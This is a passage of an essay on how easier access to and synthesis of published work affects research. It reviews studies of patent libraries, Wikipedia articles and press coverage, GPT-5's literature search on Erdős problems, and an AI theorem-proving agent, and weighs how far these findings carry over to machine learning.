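Cheaper access may do little for researchers who already have it. In a 2008 experiment that Biasi and Moser mention, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. Scientists downloaded the free articles more often but didn't cite them more within 12 months. One likely reason is that most people who might cite a physiology paper already had a subscription through their university. Biasi and Moser also suggest that a year is too short to see an effect. The effect of the reprints they studied became statistically significant only in 1947, five years after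 the reprint programme began.

### Patent libraries

Before the internet, American inventors could read patents at special libraries, and the patent office opened more of these after 1975. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) found that local patenting rose by 8 to 20% more in regions that gained a library than in similar regions that didn't. In an earlier draft, they estimated the increase at 17%.

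This is a fairly clean comparison because a patent restricts competitors across the whole country, so opening a library changes only how easily local people can read the patent.

Inventors seem to have learned something useful from what they read at the libraries, rather than just getting help with preparing patent applications. They took up more ideas from outside their region, and the libraries' effect was strongest in technologies where patents are more informative. Furman and colleagues note that disclosure is also supposed to prevent unnecessary duplication, the benefit that matters most for expensive experiments. A count of new patents doesn't measure how much duplication the libraries prevented.

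In their working paper, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) report that the boost from a nearby patent library disappeared after the internet arrived. Patents were still useful to read, but having a library nearby was no longer an advantage once everyone could read them at home. Machine-learning researchers are in much the same position as inventors after that change, because nearly all of them can reach the same public papers.

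### Putting known science where people look

The study most relevant to literature synthesis is *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017), a randomized experiment. Thompson and Hanley paid experts to write articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, then uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. They checked whether later journal papers used wording closer to the uploaded articles than to the withheld ones.

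According to Thompson and Hanley, people read the average newly uploaded chemistry article tens of thousands of times, and it led to changes in hundreds of related journal papers. Papers cited in the uploaded articles also gained citations. The overall effect resembled that of publishing a review article, but was weaker.

The science in these articles was already in print, so the experiment mostly changed how easy it was to find and understand. But for some readers, a Wikipedia article may have been the only version they could afford. Results by country could help separate the two explanations, but they changed between versions of the study. *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), a press summary of the first version, reported a stronger effect in developing countries. In the later version, the effect was strongest in the richest quarter of countries. Thompson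 and Hanley take this later result to mean that scientists with access to journals use Wikipedia as a guide to the journals.

If the later result is right, synthesis helps even people who can already read everything. But changes in wording and citations are weak evidence of faster discovery, since a chemist may describe a reaction differently after reading Wikipedia without having found anything sooner.

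Thompson and Hanley also describe a 1991 study of attention by Phillips and colleagues. During a strike at the *New York Times*, reporters still chose papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to write about, but their stories never appeared. Phillips and colleagues compared these papers with the ones the newspaper did cover, and estimated that coverage raised a paper's first-year citations by 72.8%. Most medical researchers could presumably read the journal anyway, so the coverage mainly drew their attention to particular papers. A good search tool might have a similar effect, including for papers that a reporter would never choose.

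### Old answers to open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke announced that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had used thousands of queries to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to search for existing work on these problems. They found solutions to ten problems the site listed as open and significant partial progress on eleven more.

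Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Many readers took this to mean that the model had solved the problems itself. Bloom called the post a "dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, clarified that the solutions came from the literature.

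The corrected story is more interesting for literature review, because ten complete answers had already been published and the person keeping the list had missed them. In another case, Erdős's paper contained an error, and the search found a later paper that explained and fixed it.

Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because each problem has a precise statement, so an expert can read a candidate paper and decide whether its theorem settles the question. Still, it took thousands of queries to get 21 useful results. It is also unclear how much the missing papers had delayed research. If nobody was working on a problem, finding its old solution corrected the list but didn't save anyone time.

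### A proving agent with and without abstracts

*PACE*, the October 2026 study of an AI agent that proves theorems, measured the effect of the literature more directly. The agent had to reconstruct the proofs of 51 published results, mostly about optimization, under three levels of access:

| Access | Complete proofs | Share of 51 tasks | Average proof score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web | 18 | 35.3% | 70.3 |
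| Abstracts from before the result was public | 20 | 39.2% | 75.2 |
| Live web | 29 | 56.9% | 80.8 |

The researchers kept one result for each task at each level, so the two extra proofs with abstracts could easily be luck. The proof score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose by about five points. That increase makes a small real benefit more likely. The grader was another AI model, though, and could have made mistakes in either direction.

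The live web added nine more complete proofs. Leaked solutions may account for some of these, but not necessarily all. With the older abstracts, the agent could not open any paper to read its theorems and proofs, while on the live web it could presumably read earlier papers in full as well as the solutions. *PACE* has no test in which the agent could read those papers but not the solutions, so the benefit of ordinary reading could lie anywhere between the two results.

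How the agent organized its work made a bigger difference than whether it could search abstracts. All the systems in the main comparison used the same language model and could search the same abstracts. When simply asked for a proof, the model completed 11. The full agent, which kept track of the claims it had checked and returned to them when its argument changed, completed 20. Without the abstracts, the full agent completed 18.

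### How much of this carries over

A mathematician can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, while a machine-learning researcher usually has to retest a published method. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a problem takes ten days to solve from scratch and the solution takes another ten to confirm by experiment. Finding the method in an old paper saves the machine-learning researcher the first ten days but not the second. A mathematician who finds a proof in an old paper only has to spend the time it takes to read it.

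An episode like the one with Erdős's problems is therefore less likely to speed up machine learning as much, even if the machine-learning literature contains just as many overlooked useful results. Useful results are also harder to recognise in machine learning. Mathematicians can check whether a theorem answers their question, but a method reported to make training more stable may or may not help with a particular model.

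Most machine-learning papers are already free online, so the field has little left to gain from lower prices or closer libraries. The cheap wartime books mainly helped people who couldn't otherwise afford them, and staff at the leading labs could afford any paper they wanted even if it weren't free.

The First World War is a better comparison for secrecy at AI labs than for the difficulty of searching published work. Leading labs now publish less about their methods, so outsiders and competing labs lose access to some of the best work in the field. If machine learning is anything like early twentieth-century science, this could slow progress far more than losing access to the same number of ordinary papers. A better search tool couldn't recover work that was never published. The comparison isn't exact, because AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them, which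 scientists on opposite sides of the war could hardly do.

Biasi and Moser's comparison of two fields is also relevant to the dispute about computing power. They found that cheaper books raised citations much more in mathematics than in chemistry. They explain this by pointing out that mathematicians need little besides pen and paper, while chemists also need a laboratory. With only two fields, other explanations are possible, such as mathematics books staying useful for longer.

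If they are right, better search should help most with machine-learning research that needs little computing power, such as work on small models. A team that needs thousands of chips to test an idea is more like the chemists. But chemists probably used a new handbook mainly to find ideas, while a team short of chips would gain more from learning which experiments to skip. Citation counts wouldn't measure that benefit.
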